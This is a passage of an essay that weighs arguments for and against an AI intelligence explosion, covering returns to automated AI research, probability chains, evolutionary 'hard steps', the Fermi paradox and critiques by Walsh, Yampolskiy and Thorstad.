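
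### The argument in 2026

*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues, 2026) presents the current version of the argument, which replaces the single brilliant machine with a very large workforce. Its authors include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. All of them wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*.

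Only a few thousand people now work on the most advanced AI. Training a top researcher takes many years, but a company can copy an AI system as soon as it has the chips to run the copy. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems became as good as the best human researchers, and cost about as much to run as today's leading models, one company's existing computers could run the equivalent of millions of them. These systems would improve AI software, and better software would let the same chips do more research.

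Whether this loop speeds up depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of the total research effort put into it. Each doubling of total effort takes twice as much work as the last. If r is exactly 1, the workforce also doubles each time, so every doubling of effort takes equally long. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 87% as long as the one before, and if r is 1.9, about 54%. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

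In *"AI Godfather" Hinton's First Paper on Recursive Self-Improvement*, an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, Dong Jing (2026) reports that, according to the paper, studies of three fields of AI research put the central estimate of r between about 1.2 and 1.9. By the paper's figures, if AI took over all of the research and returns stayed in that range, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half, so that a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks.

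The paper expresses much more confidence in the start of this chain than in its end. It states flatly that AI is rapidly automating AI research, citing company reports of how much of the work AI already does. It then says "some experts think" AI could automate all of the research within a few years. Stan reports that the estimate that AI might carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028 comes from "tentative extrapolations". The evidence that the loop would overcome its obstacles is "preliminary", and automation "could" lead to the explosion. Dong adds that, in the authors' view, productivity gains so far have not clearly passed the threshold for runaway acceleration.

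They also list what might prevent an explosion. Chips can't be copied like software, and a large training run can take three months or more no matter how many AI researchers there are. High-quality data from the internet may run short after 2028. The difficulty of finding new ideas may also grow faster than the workforce. *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, an Axios report (Olson, 2026), includes these doubts and says the authors consider an explosion far from certain. But it also says that self-improving models "will create" one, so a reader who stopped early would come away with a firmer claim than the authors made.

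The most doubtful step is the assumption that returns would stay the same. The estimates of r come from years when the number of human researchers and their computing power grew together. After full automation, the number of researchers could rise a thousandfold while the number of chips hardly changed. Past data are a weak guide to that situation, because it has never happened. The evidence from the companies also allows a more modest reading. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that some observers think AI tools used by human researchers are no more remarkable than spreadsheets that replaced paper.

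A forecast of automated research is different from a forecast of an explosion, though the two are easily confused. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, gave a probability of at least 60% that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor with no human involved. That is a high probability for automation, but it does not measure r. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats recent measurements of AI's contribution to research as strong evidence that full automation is closer than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that an explosion would follow.

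Much of the paper is advice to governments, including a speed limit on the growth of AI capabilities, the means to shut down dangerous experiments, and international agreements to slow down if necessary. In Chalmers's terms, the paper recommends that governments have motivational defeaters ready. This advice would be pointless to anyone who thought a singularity was inevitable.

### Mathematics as a preview

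The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is more confident in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Early in 2026 he thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. By November he expected AI systems to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to equal the best experts in every field by 2030.

He changed his mind largely because AI progressed so quickly in mathematics. In 2023, AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. By 2025, they could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. In autumn 2026, AI took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize.

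Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics, as opposed to finding proofs. Patel accepts this but thinks it matters less for AI research. Mathematicians want to understand things, and a proof is often valuable mainly for the ideas it leads to. AI companies mostly want to know whether a new recipe makes training cheaper or the model better, and they can use a recipe that nobody understands. An AI that searches patiently and knows the literature may therefore be more useful to them than to mathematicians.

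His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers published in 2017. Its main ingredient, a technique called attention, was already known. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier by combining existing ideas. If so, a tireless system that had read everything might find many more combinations.

But we know which combination to try only in hindsight. A researcher in 2015 would have had to choose among a great many, most of them useless, and spend computing power testing each one. The comparison with mathematics is weakest on testing. A computer can check a formal proof with certainty and little computing power, so an AI can try thousands of approaches and keep whichever one works. The only way to be certain that a new training recipe works on the largest models is to train a very large model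 with it. Small tests help, but some recipes that work on small models fail on large ones. The successes in mathematics are therefore good evidence that AI can search for ideas better than people can, but much weaker evidence about how fast it could test them.

Patel's conclusion also requires skill at AI research to carry over to every other field. Chalmers considered the possibility that it would not, which he called a "correlation obstacle". Programming ability, for example, might explode without a matching ability to wage war or make peace. He thought enough abilities would probably rise together to make an explosion interesting, but he left the question open.

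### Multiplying the steps

All of these arguments are chains, and a chain can seem more probable than it is because each link seems plausible by itself. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, proposed a simple check. Let A be the arrival of human-level AI within 100 years, B its rapid improvement of itself far beyond human level, and C a transformation of the world so great that it ends the human era. On Vinge's account, C requires B and B requires A, so

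p(C) = p(A) × p(B|A) × p(C|B).

If someone gives each step a 70% chance, the product is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so that person should think the conclusion is more likely false than true.

Nielsen asked what range a reasonable person could defend for each probability, given how little anyone understood about intelligence, rather than arguing for particular numbers. He thought that someone who put the probability of human-level AI at 1% or 99% would be claiming an insight that nobody had. He also suggested narrower ranges for people with moderate views.

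| View | p(A) | p(B\|A) | p(C\|B) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest reasonable | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2% |
| Lowest moderate | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.2% |
| Highest moderate | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 51% |
| Highest reasonable | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 73% |

Each input in the last row is at most nine times its counterpart in the first, but the product is more than 360 times as large. Even the products for the two moderate views differ by a factor of about 43. Nielsen concluded that few people could reasonably dismiss the singularity. Certainty that it will happen is just as hard to justify from his table, because even the most enthusiastic row leaves a 27% chance that it will not happen within the century.

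Nielsen's range for p(A), the probability of human-level AI within 100 years, is out of date. He wrote before deep learning transformed the field, and a 10% chance would now be hard to defend. Raising p(A) to 95% and keeping his moderate ranges for the other two steps gives an overall probability between about 6% and 61%. Most of the remaining disagreement is about what happens after human-level AI arrives.

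### When multiplying misleads

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks people should avoid this kind of calculation altogether. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, he cites a 2015 forecast by Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave each stage a 50% chance, which put Trump's overall chance below 2%. After Trump had passed four stages, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance, but prediction markets put it at 74%, and Trump went on to win the nomination.

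In a passage that Jeff Kaufman quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Yudkowsky mainly argues that people estimating the probability of a later stage must assume that all the earlier ones have happened. A candidate who has won four stages is stronger than he seemed at the start, so his estimated chance at the fifth should go up. People forget to make that adjustment, hesitate to give any stage a probability as high as 95% because it sounds overconfident, and overlook other routes to the same result.

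Nielsen's own ranges show how much the adjustment can matter. Suppose you give each of his two moderate views a 50% chance of being right. The overall probability is then the average of 1.2% and 51.2%, or about 26%. If you instead average the two figures for each step and then multiply, you get 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.55, or about 14%. This is too low because human-level AI is much more likely to arrive if the optimistic view is correct, so its arrival would be a reason to expect the next step too. Once you account for this, the probabilities for the three steps are 50%, 68% and 77%.

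Adding stages can also lower the estimate. A commenter on Nielsen's post suggested another step between B and C, that the new machines would care about the physical world and not retreat into virtual ones. Nielsen replied that splitting a step changes nothing, since the probabilities of the two halves must multiply to the probability of the whole. The commenter answered that people do not choose their numbers that way. If they gave each half a range of 0.2 to 0.9, as Nielsen had for the whole step, the combined range would fall to between 0.04 and 0.81. Nielsen was right about the mathematics, but people do choose numbers the way the commenter described. Ten stages at 80% each give an overall probability of 11%, and an overall probability of 70% would require each stage to be about 96.5% likely.

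Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is a useful check on overconfidence in a single vivid story, as long as the steps are few and necessary. Yudkowsky's warning applies when the list is long, when steps share a cause, or when events could bypass a step.

The first two of the three premises in Chalmers's argument share a cause. If machine learning produces human-level AI, it will probably produce something better soon afterwards, so anyone who assumes the first premise should give the second a high probability, perhaps 95%. The third premise depends on whether each later improvement will be harder to find than the last, and building a human-level machine would provide little evidence about that. A forecaster who is unsure about diminishing returns therefore has no reason to give the third premise a probability much above 70% merely because the first two hold.

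A forecast must then allow for defeaters. Someone who is 80% confident in the three premises together, and thinks there is a 70% chance that no defeater will interfere, should put the probability of superintelligence by this route at 56%. If confidence in the premises falls to 70%, the probability drops to 49%, just below even odds.

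## The case that it is an improbable outcome of evolution

Chalmers's argument begins with a civilisation that already has computers. A sceptic can begin billions of years earlier, with the first living cells, and from there a singularity looks extremely unlikely. Natural selection has no goal and favours whatever reproduces well in current conditions, and most lineages have never moved towards technology. Humans are the only species on Earth to have built a computer, and their existence depended on events that might not have happened, such as the origin of complex cells and the asteroid impact that wiped out the large dinosaurs. People then had to invent farming, science and industry, and they still have to avoid destroying themselves, stagnating or turning to something else. The sceptic multiplies the probabilities of all these steps and concludes that a singularity is a rare outcome among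 a vast number of possible ones, most of which involve extinction or creatures that never make a tool.

If this is right, no law of accelerating evolution leads from the first cells to a singularity. But biologists disagree about whether technological intelligence was improbable. Even if it was, it doesn't follow that a singularity is improbable now.

### Gould's tape and Conway Morris's reply

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould gave the best-known version of this idea in his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*. He imagined rewinding the history of life like a tape, erasing everything after some early point, and letting it run again. His example was the Burgess Shale, a Canadian fossil bed that preserves sea animals from about 500 million years ago. Most of their body designs died out. *A network analysis of early arthropod evolution* explains that Gould attributed this to accidents, such as unpredictable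 catastrophes, rather than to weaknesses in their anatomy. He concluded that even after a million replays, "I doubt that anything like *Homo sapiens* would ever evolve again" (quoted in Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018, *Contingency and determinism in evolution*).

Gould never defined "contingency" precisely, and Blount and colleagues find two ideas in his writing. One is that a replay of evolution from exactly the same starting point could end differently, because mutations occur at random. The other is that a small change early on could have large effects later. An outcome could be contingent in both ways, and biologists have since tested for each.

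In *Evolution*, the Cambridge palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris (2010) concluded, by contrast, that something very like a human is "an evolutionary inevitability". His evidence is convergence, in which separate lineages evolve the same solution. Flight evolved at least twice, and perhaps four times, among the group of dinosaurs that includes the birds. Palaeontologists have mistaken several earlier reptiles for dinosaurs because their bodies were so similar. One single-celled parasite has evolved the shape of a tapeworm, with attachment structures and what look like segments. He argues that organisms have a limited number of ways to survive and of designs that work. According to *Ecology drives the degree of convergence*, a study of fish in extreme environments, he compares evolution to a drop of water that gravity pulls along a predictable path to the sea.

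Convergence is good evidence that many features are easy to evolve, but separate lineages may converge only because they inherited the same improbable feature from a common ancestor. Eyes have evolved perhaps 40 times, yet all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which were already present in the animals' common ancestor. Conway Morris also has no example of engineers evolving outside the human lineage, although crows and octopuses use tools.

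However, any species that could build computers could bring about a singularity, so technological intelligence must be more probable than *Homo sapiens*, the species Gould had in mind. It is hard to tell how much more probable by comparing animals alone.

### Twelve populations of bacteria

Gould thought his experiment was impossible, but the biologist Richard Lenski had begun a small version of it a year before the book came out. In February 1988, Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestor. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population to a fresh flask, where the bacteria double nearly seven times before they run out of food. Every 500 generations they freeze a sample, which they can later revive. According to Michigan State University's *Evolution in Action*, the experiment moved back to the university in September 2025 and is still running.

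All twelve populations evolved alike in many ways. They grew faster, produced larger cells and became much better at competing for glucose, their usual food. Mutations often occurred in the same genes, though rarely at the same place within them.

The flasks also contained a large supply of citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use as food when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, one population evolved the ability to use it. None of the other eleven had done so after more than 65,000 generations.

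The change might have needed a single extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any population at any time, or it might have needed earlier mutations that only this population had. To find out which, Zachary Blount and colleagues revived bacteria from 16 points in the population's history and replayed its evolution thousands of times. Citrate use evolved again only in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later, so something earlier in the population's history had made it more likely.

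Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, inserted the crucial genetic change into bacteria from different points in the experiment. The change seemed to give the original ancestor an advantage of about 1%. But in the early generations, other mutations, which improved the use of glucose, gave much larger advantages, so any citrate users would have lost the competition. The change was harmful in 11 of 23 strains from later generations, and reduced fitness by more than 20% in five of those 11. It became useful again only after further mutations, and by then competition had slowed enough for a weak new ability to survive.

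Conway Morris had already answered the first citrate results. He pointed out that most other microbes can use citrate and that wild *E. coli* sometimes acquire the ability by picking up genes from elsewhere. He accepted that the accident was genuine but called it "of only parochial relevance". That is a fair point about microbes in general. It was reasonable to be confident that some microbe would come to use citrate, but not that the bacteria in a particular flask would.

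We don't know whether many lineages could have evolved human-like intelligence or only ours, so we don't know how many chances evolution had to produce it. Blount and colleagues reviewed 51 laboratory studies and concluded that evolution is surprisingly repeatable among close relatives but less so among more distant ones. Their review does not settle how repeatable evolution is over hundreds of millions of years.

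### Carter's hard steps

In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter used the date of our arrival to estimate how improbable we are. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) explains his reasoning before criticising it. People appeared about 4.6 billion years after the Earth formed, and the Sun's stable lifetime is about 10 billion years, so the two periods differ by a factor of about two. Carter thought this needed explaining, since the speed of evolution and the lifetime of a star have no obvious connection.

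Carter argued that intelligent life is rare because intelligence takes, on average, much longer to evolve than the Sun's lifetime. If the average time were much shorter, we should have appeared when the Earth was young. It would be a coincidence if the two times were about the same. If the average time is much longer, most planets never produce intelligent life, but those that do tend to produce it late, as ours did.

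He explained the long average time by "hard steps", evolutionary changes that each usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. The probability P of completing n of them, one after another, in time T follows the rule

P ∝ Tⁿ.

Suppose there are three hard steps that each take 50 billion years on average, and that a planet stays habitable for 5 billion. Each step has roughly a 10% chance of happening in that time. The chance of all three happening is about 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. But they must happen in the right order, which is one of six possible orders, so the chance falls to about 1 in 6,000. If the planet stayed habitable for twice as long, the chance would be about 2³, or eight, times as high.

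The rule also predicts that on the rare planets that complete all n steps, the last step comes on average n/(n + 1) of the way through the habitable period.

| Hard steps | Average time of the last step, as a share of the habitable period | Chance that a successful planet finishes within the first 80% | Gain from doubling the time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 2 times |
| 2 | 67% | 64% | 4 times |
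| 3 | 75% | 51% | 8 times |
| 5 | 83% | 33% | 32 times |
| 7 | 88% | 21% | 128 times |
| 20 | 95% | 1% | about a million times |

Carter believed that life had billions of years left, which put us near the middle of Earth's habitable period and suggested one or two hard steps. Researchers now expect the brightening Sun to end complex life in one to two billion years. On that estimate, 70–80% of that period has passed, which is consistent with a larger number of hard steps.

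The usual candidates for hard steps are the origins of life, of photosynthesis that releases oxygen, of complex cells, of animals and of humans. They are spaced fairly evenly, about 840 million years apart on average, and the longest gap is only two or three times the shortest. Hard steps should produce that pattern. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) quotes an example from the economist Robin Hanson that explains why. A burglar has one hour to pick five locks, which would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Almost every attempt fails. In the few that succeed, the three hardest locks take roughly the same time, around 15 or 20 minutes each, because the hour leaves no time for anything longer. Even a lock that would normally take a million years would take about that long in a successful attempt.

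The dates can therefore suggest how many hard steps there were, but not how hard they were. They are compatible with intelligence arising on one planet in a thousand or on vastly fewer.

### Were the steps hard at all?

Mills and colleagues, who include geobiologists and astronomers, question whether evolution had any hard steps. The main reason to think an event was improbable is that it happened only once, and they offer other explanations for why it did.

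Other cases may have disappeared. More than a billion years ago, the ancestor of plants and most algae gained the ability to photosynthesise by taking in a bacterium. Biologists long thought this had happened only once, until they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same thing about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, we would probably never have known about this second case.

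The first success may also prevent a second. Once one group occupies a way of life, newcomers have to compete with well-adapted rivals. The first group may also change the conditions that allowed it to arise. For example, life began in an atmosphere without oxygen and later added oxygen to it. People may have done something similar by driving out the other human species, such as the Neanderthals.

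A lack of oxygen could explain why humans arrived so late, although Carter wrote that it was hard to think of a reason for a great delay. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need air with at least 53–59% of today's oxygen, and an open fire needs about 88%. Oxygen settled at those levels only about 400 million years ago, so for the first 91% of the Earth's history people could not have lived here or smelted iron.

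If the period suitable for people began 400 million years ago and lasts another billion, we arrived less than 30% of the way through it, so our arrival no longer looks late. There could have been one hard step since the period began, or none, but two would be difficult to reconcile with this timing, because only about 8% of planets that completed both within the period would have done so this early.

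Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved Carter's model. The rise of oxygen might itself have been a rare accident of geology, which would make it a hard step of another kind. They propose testing their idea by examining the atmospheres of Earth-like planets around other stars, since oxygen should be common on the older planets if there are no hard steps. Hanson defends Carter's model in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, and thinks that between three and nine hard steps explain the history of life reasonably well.

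The sceptic's first premise is still an open question, because the timing does not show that intelligence is rare and nobody has shown that it is common.

### What evolution tells engineers

Chalmers uses the same history to argue the opposite, that engineers should be able to match what blind evolution achieved. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom found a gap in this argument. Even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the inhabitants of that planet would still look back and see that evolution had succeeded. Because of this observation selection effect, in which only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to ask the question, we cannot infer from our own planet how common such success is.

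The seriousness of the problem depends on a dispute about probability. In one thought experiment, a fair coin toss determines whether ten people (heads) or a thousand (tails) are created, each in a numbered room, and you find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. One school reasons as if you were picked at random from everyone who exists. You were certain to be in one of those rooms if the coin landed heads but had only a 1% chance if it landed tails, so heads is 100 times more likely than tails. The other school also counts your existence as evidence for tails, since tails would create 100 times as many people. This cancels the evidence from your room number, so the odds are even.

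The second school's rule implies that intelligence almost certainly evolves easily, because there would then be many more observers. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that someone who followed the rule should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it does, even if all the other evidence favored the opposite conclusion by a trillion trillion to one. They admit that many people will object to such confidence from so little evidence.

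Under the first school's rule, our own existence is no evidence of how easily intelligence evolves, but other facts can be. Observers must find that intelligence evolved once on their planet, but not that anything like it evolved twice. The last common ancestor of octopuses and people, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny worm with a very simple nervous system, yet octopuses have good memories and use tools. Crows and elephants also became clever separately. So it probably wasn't very hard for fairly clever animals to evolve from ones with simple nervous systems. Under the hard-steps model, the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees are also unlikely to contain more than one hard step.

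Both findings suggest that any extraordinary luck came mostly early, in the chemistry of life and the first complex cells. Engineers do not have to repeat those steps, since they can run a computer on electricity from the grid. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument but does not defeat it. They add that an octopus's brain may work in a way that could never lead to human-level thought, and that a single hard step between ape and human would be enough to create a problem for the argument.

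They also checked whether computers could repeat evolution. Simulating all the nervous systems of the past billion years within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second. The fastest supercomputer of 2012 managed 10¹⁶, and a century of Moore's law would not have closed the gap. AI developers instead trained programs on text and images that people had made, and so began with the products of human intelligence. The success of those programs is now much better evidence about what engineers can build than the evolution of intelligence in octopuses.

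### The odds then and the odds now

Suppose the sceptic is right about the past, and a planet with simple cells has only a one-in-a-million chance of ever producing engineers. Suppose also that half of all civilisations with engineers go on to have a singularity. Four billion years ago, the chance of a singularity on Earth was one in two million, and today it is one half. If the chance of producing engineers were instead one in a trillion, the earlier chance of a singularity would be a million times smaller, but today's would still be one half.

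The improbability of the past therefore has no direct bearing on the future. Lenski's bacteria are a small-scale example. At the start, citrate use would have seemed very unlikely to evolve in that particular flask. But after the first weak citrate users appeared, at about generation 31,500, their descendants took over the population in only about 1,500 more generations.

The past could still matter indirectly if the remaining steps were like those already taken, and we should then expect to wait hundreds of millions of years. Hanson believes there were hard steps in the past, but thinks we now face only short delays and what he calls "try-once" steps, which succeed or fail at once and allow no second attempt. A nuclear war that destroyed civilisation would be such a failure.

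The main reason to expect technology to develop differently from biological evolution is that people design it. Natural selection depends on useful mutations arising, and each stage has to survive on its own merits, whereas an engineer can copy an idea from another field or keep a failed prototype for later. *An Evolutionary Singularity*, in ACM Ubiquity, discusses the historian Yuval Harari's book *Sapiens*. Harari allows that a chance rewiring of the brain about 70,000 years ago may have given people the ability to believe in imaginary things, but he thinks design is now replacing natural selection.

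The sceptic is more convincing in denying that any law guaranteed the rise of a technological civilisation. If the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs had missed, there might be no engineers on Earth today. This counts against writers who trace a single trend from the Big Bang to the microchip. But it does not show that a singularity is avoidable, because the earlier definition of inevitability assumes that a technological civilisation already exists.

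### What civilisations usually do next

The sceptic's other branches (extinction, stagnation and different paths) are all still possible, but we have no way to estimate their probability from evolution. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which would imply roughly a 0.01% chance of extinction per century. But that rate comes from species without nuclear weapons, so it is weak evidence about our own risk.

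Human history is not much more helpful. Farming began independently in several parts of the world, which suggests that it was likely once the climate allowed it. Modern industry began once, in Britain, and spread so quickly that no other region had time to start it independently. We therefore can't tell whether it was a rare accident or would have happened elsewhere a few centuries later, and Mills and colleagues face the same difficulty with complex cells. Before modern industry, many societies went centuries without sustained growth. This suggests that stagnation is at least a normal condition for people, although those societies did not have thousands of well-funded laboratories competing to avoid it.

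Harari himself expects our species to disappear within about a century because people will choose to turn themselves or their descendants into something else, rather than because machines will attack. They might do this by altering genes, joining bodies to machines, or creating wholly artificial minds. He also believes people will find these new powers too attractive to refuse, so he is hardly a sceptic about radical change. His path might well count as a singularity by Vinge's biological route.

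The AI researcher Alexey Potapov (2018), in *Technological Singularity*, goes further and argues that evolution gives a positive reason to expect a singularity. He relies on the "metasystem transition", the cyberneticist Valentin Turchin's term for separate systems coming under a new, higher level of control, as when single cells became parts of animals and individual people became parts of societies with a shared language. Potapov predicts another such transition and expects the complexity of the resulting system to double in less than half a year. But he doubts that the transition will be purely technological or truly singular.

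Potapov is right that evolution is not only a tree of random branches, since some changes open up possibilities that did not exist before. But the transitions that led to us are not a fair sample. Biologists who study major transitions also include the colonies of naked mole-rats and of the Portuguese man o' war, a jellyfish-like animal made up of many smaller ones, and neither has led to anything resembling technology. Mills and colleagues call it a category error to treat these transitions as milestones on the way to human intelligence. The fact that several have occurred is some reason to think more are possible, but it does not show that another is due or how fast it would be.

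### The silence of the sky

Other civilisations would be the ideal evidence, but we have found none. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked where everybody was. Even slow spacecraft could cross our galaxy in about 100 million years, roughly a hundredth of its age, yet we see no sign that anyone has come. Hanson proposed that there must be a "Great Filter", at least one very improbable step between lifeless matter and a civilisation that spreads among the stars. We may have been lucky enough to pass the filter already, or it may lie ahead, which would mean that something usually stops civilisations like ours.

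Katja Grace, whose argument Shulman and Bostrom summarise, reasons roughly that the silence is evidence against a singularity. If civilisations often produced superintelligent machines, some of those machines should have spread far enough for us to notice. She adopts the second school's rule, on which observers like us are probably common and the filter therefore probably lies ahead. An AI should be better than people at getting past most obstacles to space travel, so the silence suggests that AI of that power is rare. Shulman and Bostrom reply that the same rule also implies that we are probably living in a computer simulation, in which case the empty sky may not be real evidence.

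Without that rule, the silence is weak evidence about whether intelligent species go on to produce singularities, and it is weakest for anyone who accepts the sceptic's first premise, that intelligence is an evolutionary fluke. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that singularities usually follow once engineers exist, and an independent 50% chance that civilisations are so rare that we would see nothing either way. Suppose also that any singularity in the galaxy would be visible from Earth. The silence then rules out one of four equally likely cases, the one in which civilisations are common and singularities usually follow. Your probability that singularities usually follow drops from 50% to 33%. But if you begin 90% sure that civilisations are rare, it drops only to 47%.

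Even those small reductions are justified only if we have searched thoroughly enough. Mills and colleagues report that most scientists who search for alien signals do not find the silence puzzling, because they have examined so little of the sky. The galaxy could also contain many superintelligent machines and look much as it does now if they had reasons to stay at home or used technology that we would not recognise.

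## The case that self-improvement will slow down before it runs away

Other sceptics accept that machines will surpass people and help to design their own successors, but doubt that the process will run away. They think each improvement will be harder to find than the last, or that some part of the work will be hard to speed up. They therefore expect AI research to settle into steady progress or level off, even if no ban or war interrupts it.

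### Walsh's six arguments and Yampolskiy's replies

Walsh gave six arguments of this kind in 2016, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, replied to each in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017). Yampolskiy was replying partly to his own arguments, since he had published almost the same objections a year before Walsh. Both are uncertain whether a singularity will happen, but Walsh considers it improbable and Yampolskiy leans towards thinking it will.

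Walsh first argues, adapting Vinge, that a faster-thinking dog would still be unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy replies that nobody has spent thousands of years training a dog, and that an Intel 286, a chip from the 1980s, is too slow to recognise live speech but could do it if it ran faster. The comparison with the chip works only because programmers already know how to write speech recognition software. Extra speed would help a dog much less, because it has no method for playing chess.

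Walsh also sees no reason why human intelligence should be a tipping point. Advocates assume that people are clever enough to build a machine that can start the runaway, which is part of what they need to prove. Yampolskiy replies with the Church-Turing thesis, which says roughly that a simple idealised computer can work out anything a person can work out by following rules. This puts human minds in a special class of universal machines. But an ordinary laptop with enough memory belongs to the same class, and it doesn't design AI. A better reply is that human level matters in practice because machines that reach it can take over from the people who now do the research.

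Both men think the strongest objection may be what Walsh calls the meta-intelligence argument, that being good at a task is different from being good at improving your ability to do it. By 2016 deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech, but this had done nothing to improve deep learning itself. People also find it easier to learn a new skill than to become better at learning in general. Yampolskiy answers that a superintelligent machine would by definition be better than people at everything, including AI research. That is true, and such a machine would find any improvements that exist, but there may be few of them, and a machine short of superintelligence may be unable to find them.

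Walsh's next argument is diminishing returns. If the first machine has an intelligence of 1 and its successors add 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, they can improve forever without reaching 2. Yampolskiy points out that shrinking gains can still add up without limit. If the successors add 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on, the total eventually passes any number you choose. He is right about the mathematics, but the total rises extremely slowly.

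| Gain from each redesign | After 10 redesigns | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 2.6 | 13,781 | about 10⁴¹ |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 ... | 3.0 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 ... | 1.999 | just under 2 | just under 2 |

With Yampolskiy's series, it would take more than 10⁴³ redesigns to produce a machine a hundred times as intelligent as the first.

Small gains could still add up quickly if the redesigns came faster and faster. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the time needed for each redesign falls rapidly towards zero. If the first redesign took a year and each later one took half as long as the last, the 26th would take about a second. With Yampolskiy's gains, the machine would by then be less than four times as intelligent as the first. Ord thinks each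 kind of improvement probably takes some minimum time. A program can rewrite the software around an AI model in seconds, but training a better model takes months, and replacing the machines that print computer chips could take decades.

Walsh's last two arguments concern limits. Physical laws restrict any thinking machine, and intelligence may have undiscovered limits of its own, just as people seem unable to maintain more than about 250 stable relationships. Some problems are also too hard for any computer. If each extra item doubles the work needed to solve a problem, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more items. Yampolskiy replies that the limits may be far above human intelligence, and that a machine doesn't have to solve impossible problems to count as superintelligent. Walsh concedes the first point, since he sees no reason to think people are near the limit.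 The second also seems right, because people can't solve those problems either, and a machine could be far better than us at everything else.

### The strict claim that Thorstad attacks

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, concedes more than most critics do. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that AI may approach the human level. He disputes a strict version of the claim about growth, in which AI improves its own general intelligence at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person and human history has changed fundamentally.

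Ordinary exponential growth is often too slow to produce a singularity. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. Most advocates therefore have hyperbolic growth in mind. In a model from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, intelligence increases a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

Thorstad thinks that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. He means that the claim is improbable before we look at the arguments for it, so a few suggestive considerations can't make it likely. This rule is sound, but how much evidence it requires depends on how improbable the claim is at the start. Hutter quotes Hanson's estimate that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. The pace of growth has therefore jumped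 twice already, by factors of about 280 and 60, so a third large jump shouldn't seem wildly improbable. This record gives much less support to the idea that growth will keep accelerating until machines are a thousand times as intelligent as people, since on Hanson's account each jump led to a new, steadier rate. Thorstad's burden of proof is therefore fair for Bostrom's model but too heavy for milder forecasts.

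Thorstad then gives four reasons to expect growth to slow. One is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the fish that are easy to catch go first. Better researchers don't change this, because the remaining ideas are still harder to find. But the total catch can still rise if the number of people fishing increases fast enough, as it would if AI could copy itself. The analogy doesn't show whether researchers would multiply faster than the difficulty grows, which is the question of whether r, the returns to research, is above 1.

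Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. Even if AI improved most of its own components very quickly, it would still have to wait for the slowest. New hardware requires mines, power stations and factories, which nobody could make thousands of times more efficient overnight. Chips also face physical constraints, since the transistors in the best ones are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and engineers can push only so much energy through a circuit before it overheats. Thorstad argues that growth will probably slow while engineers look for ways around such obstacles, though he doesn't claim they will never find any.

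His remaining reason is that intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein structure prediction, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

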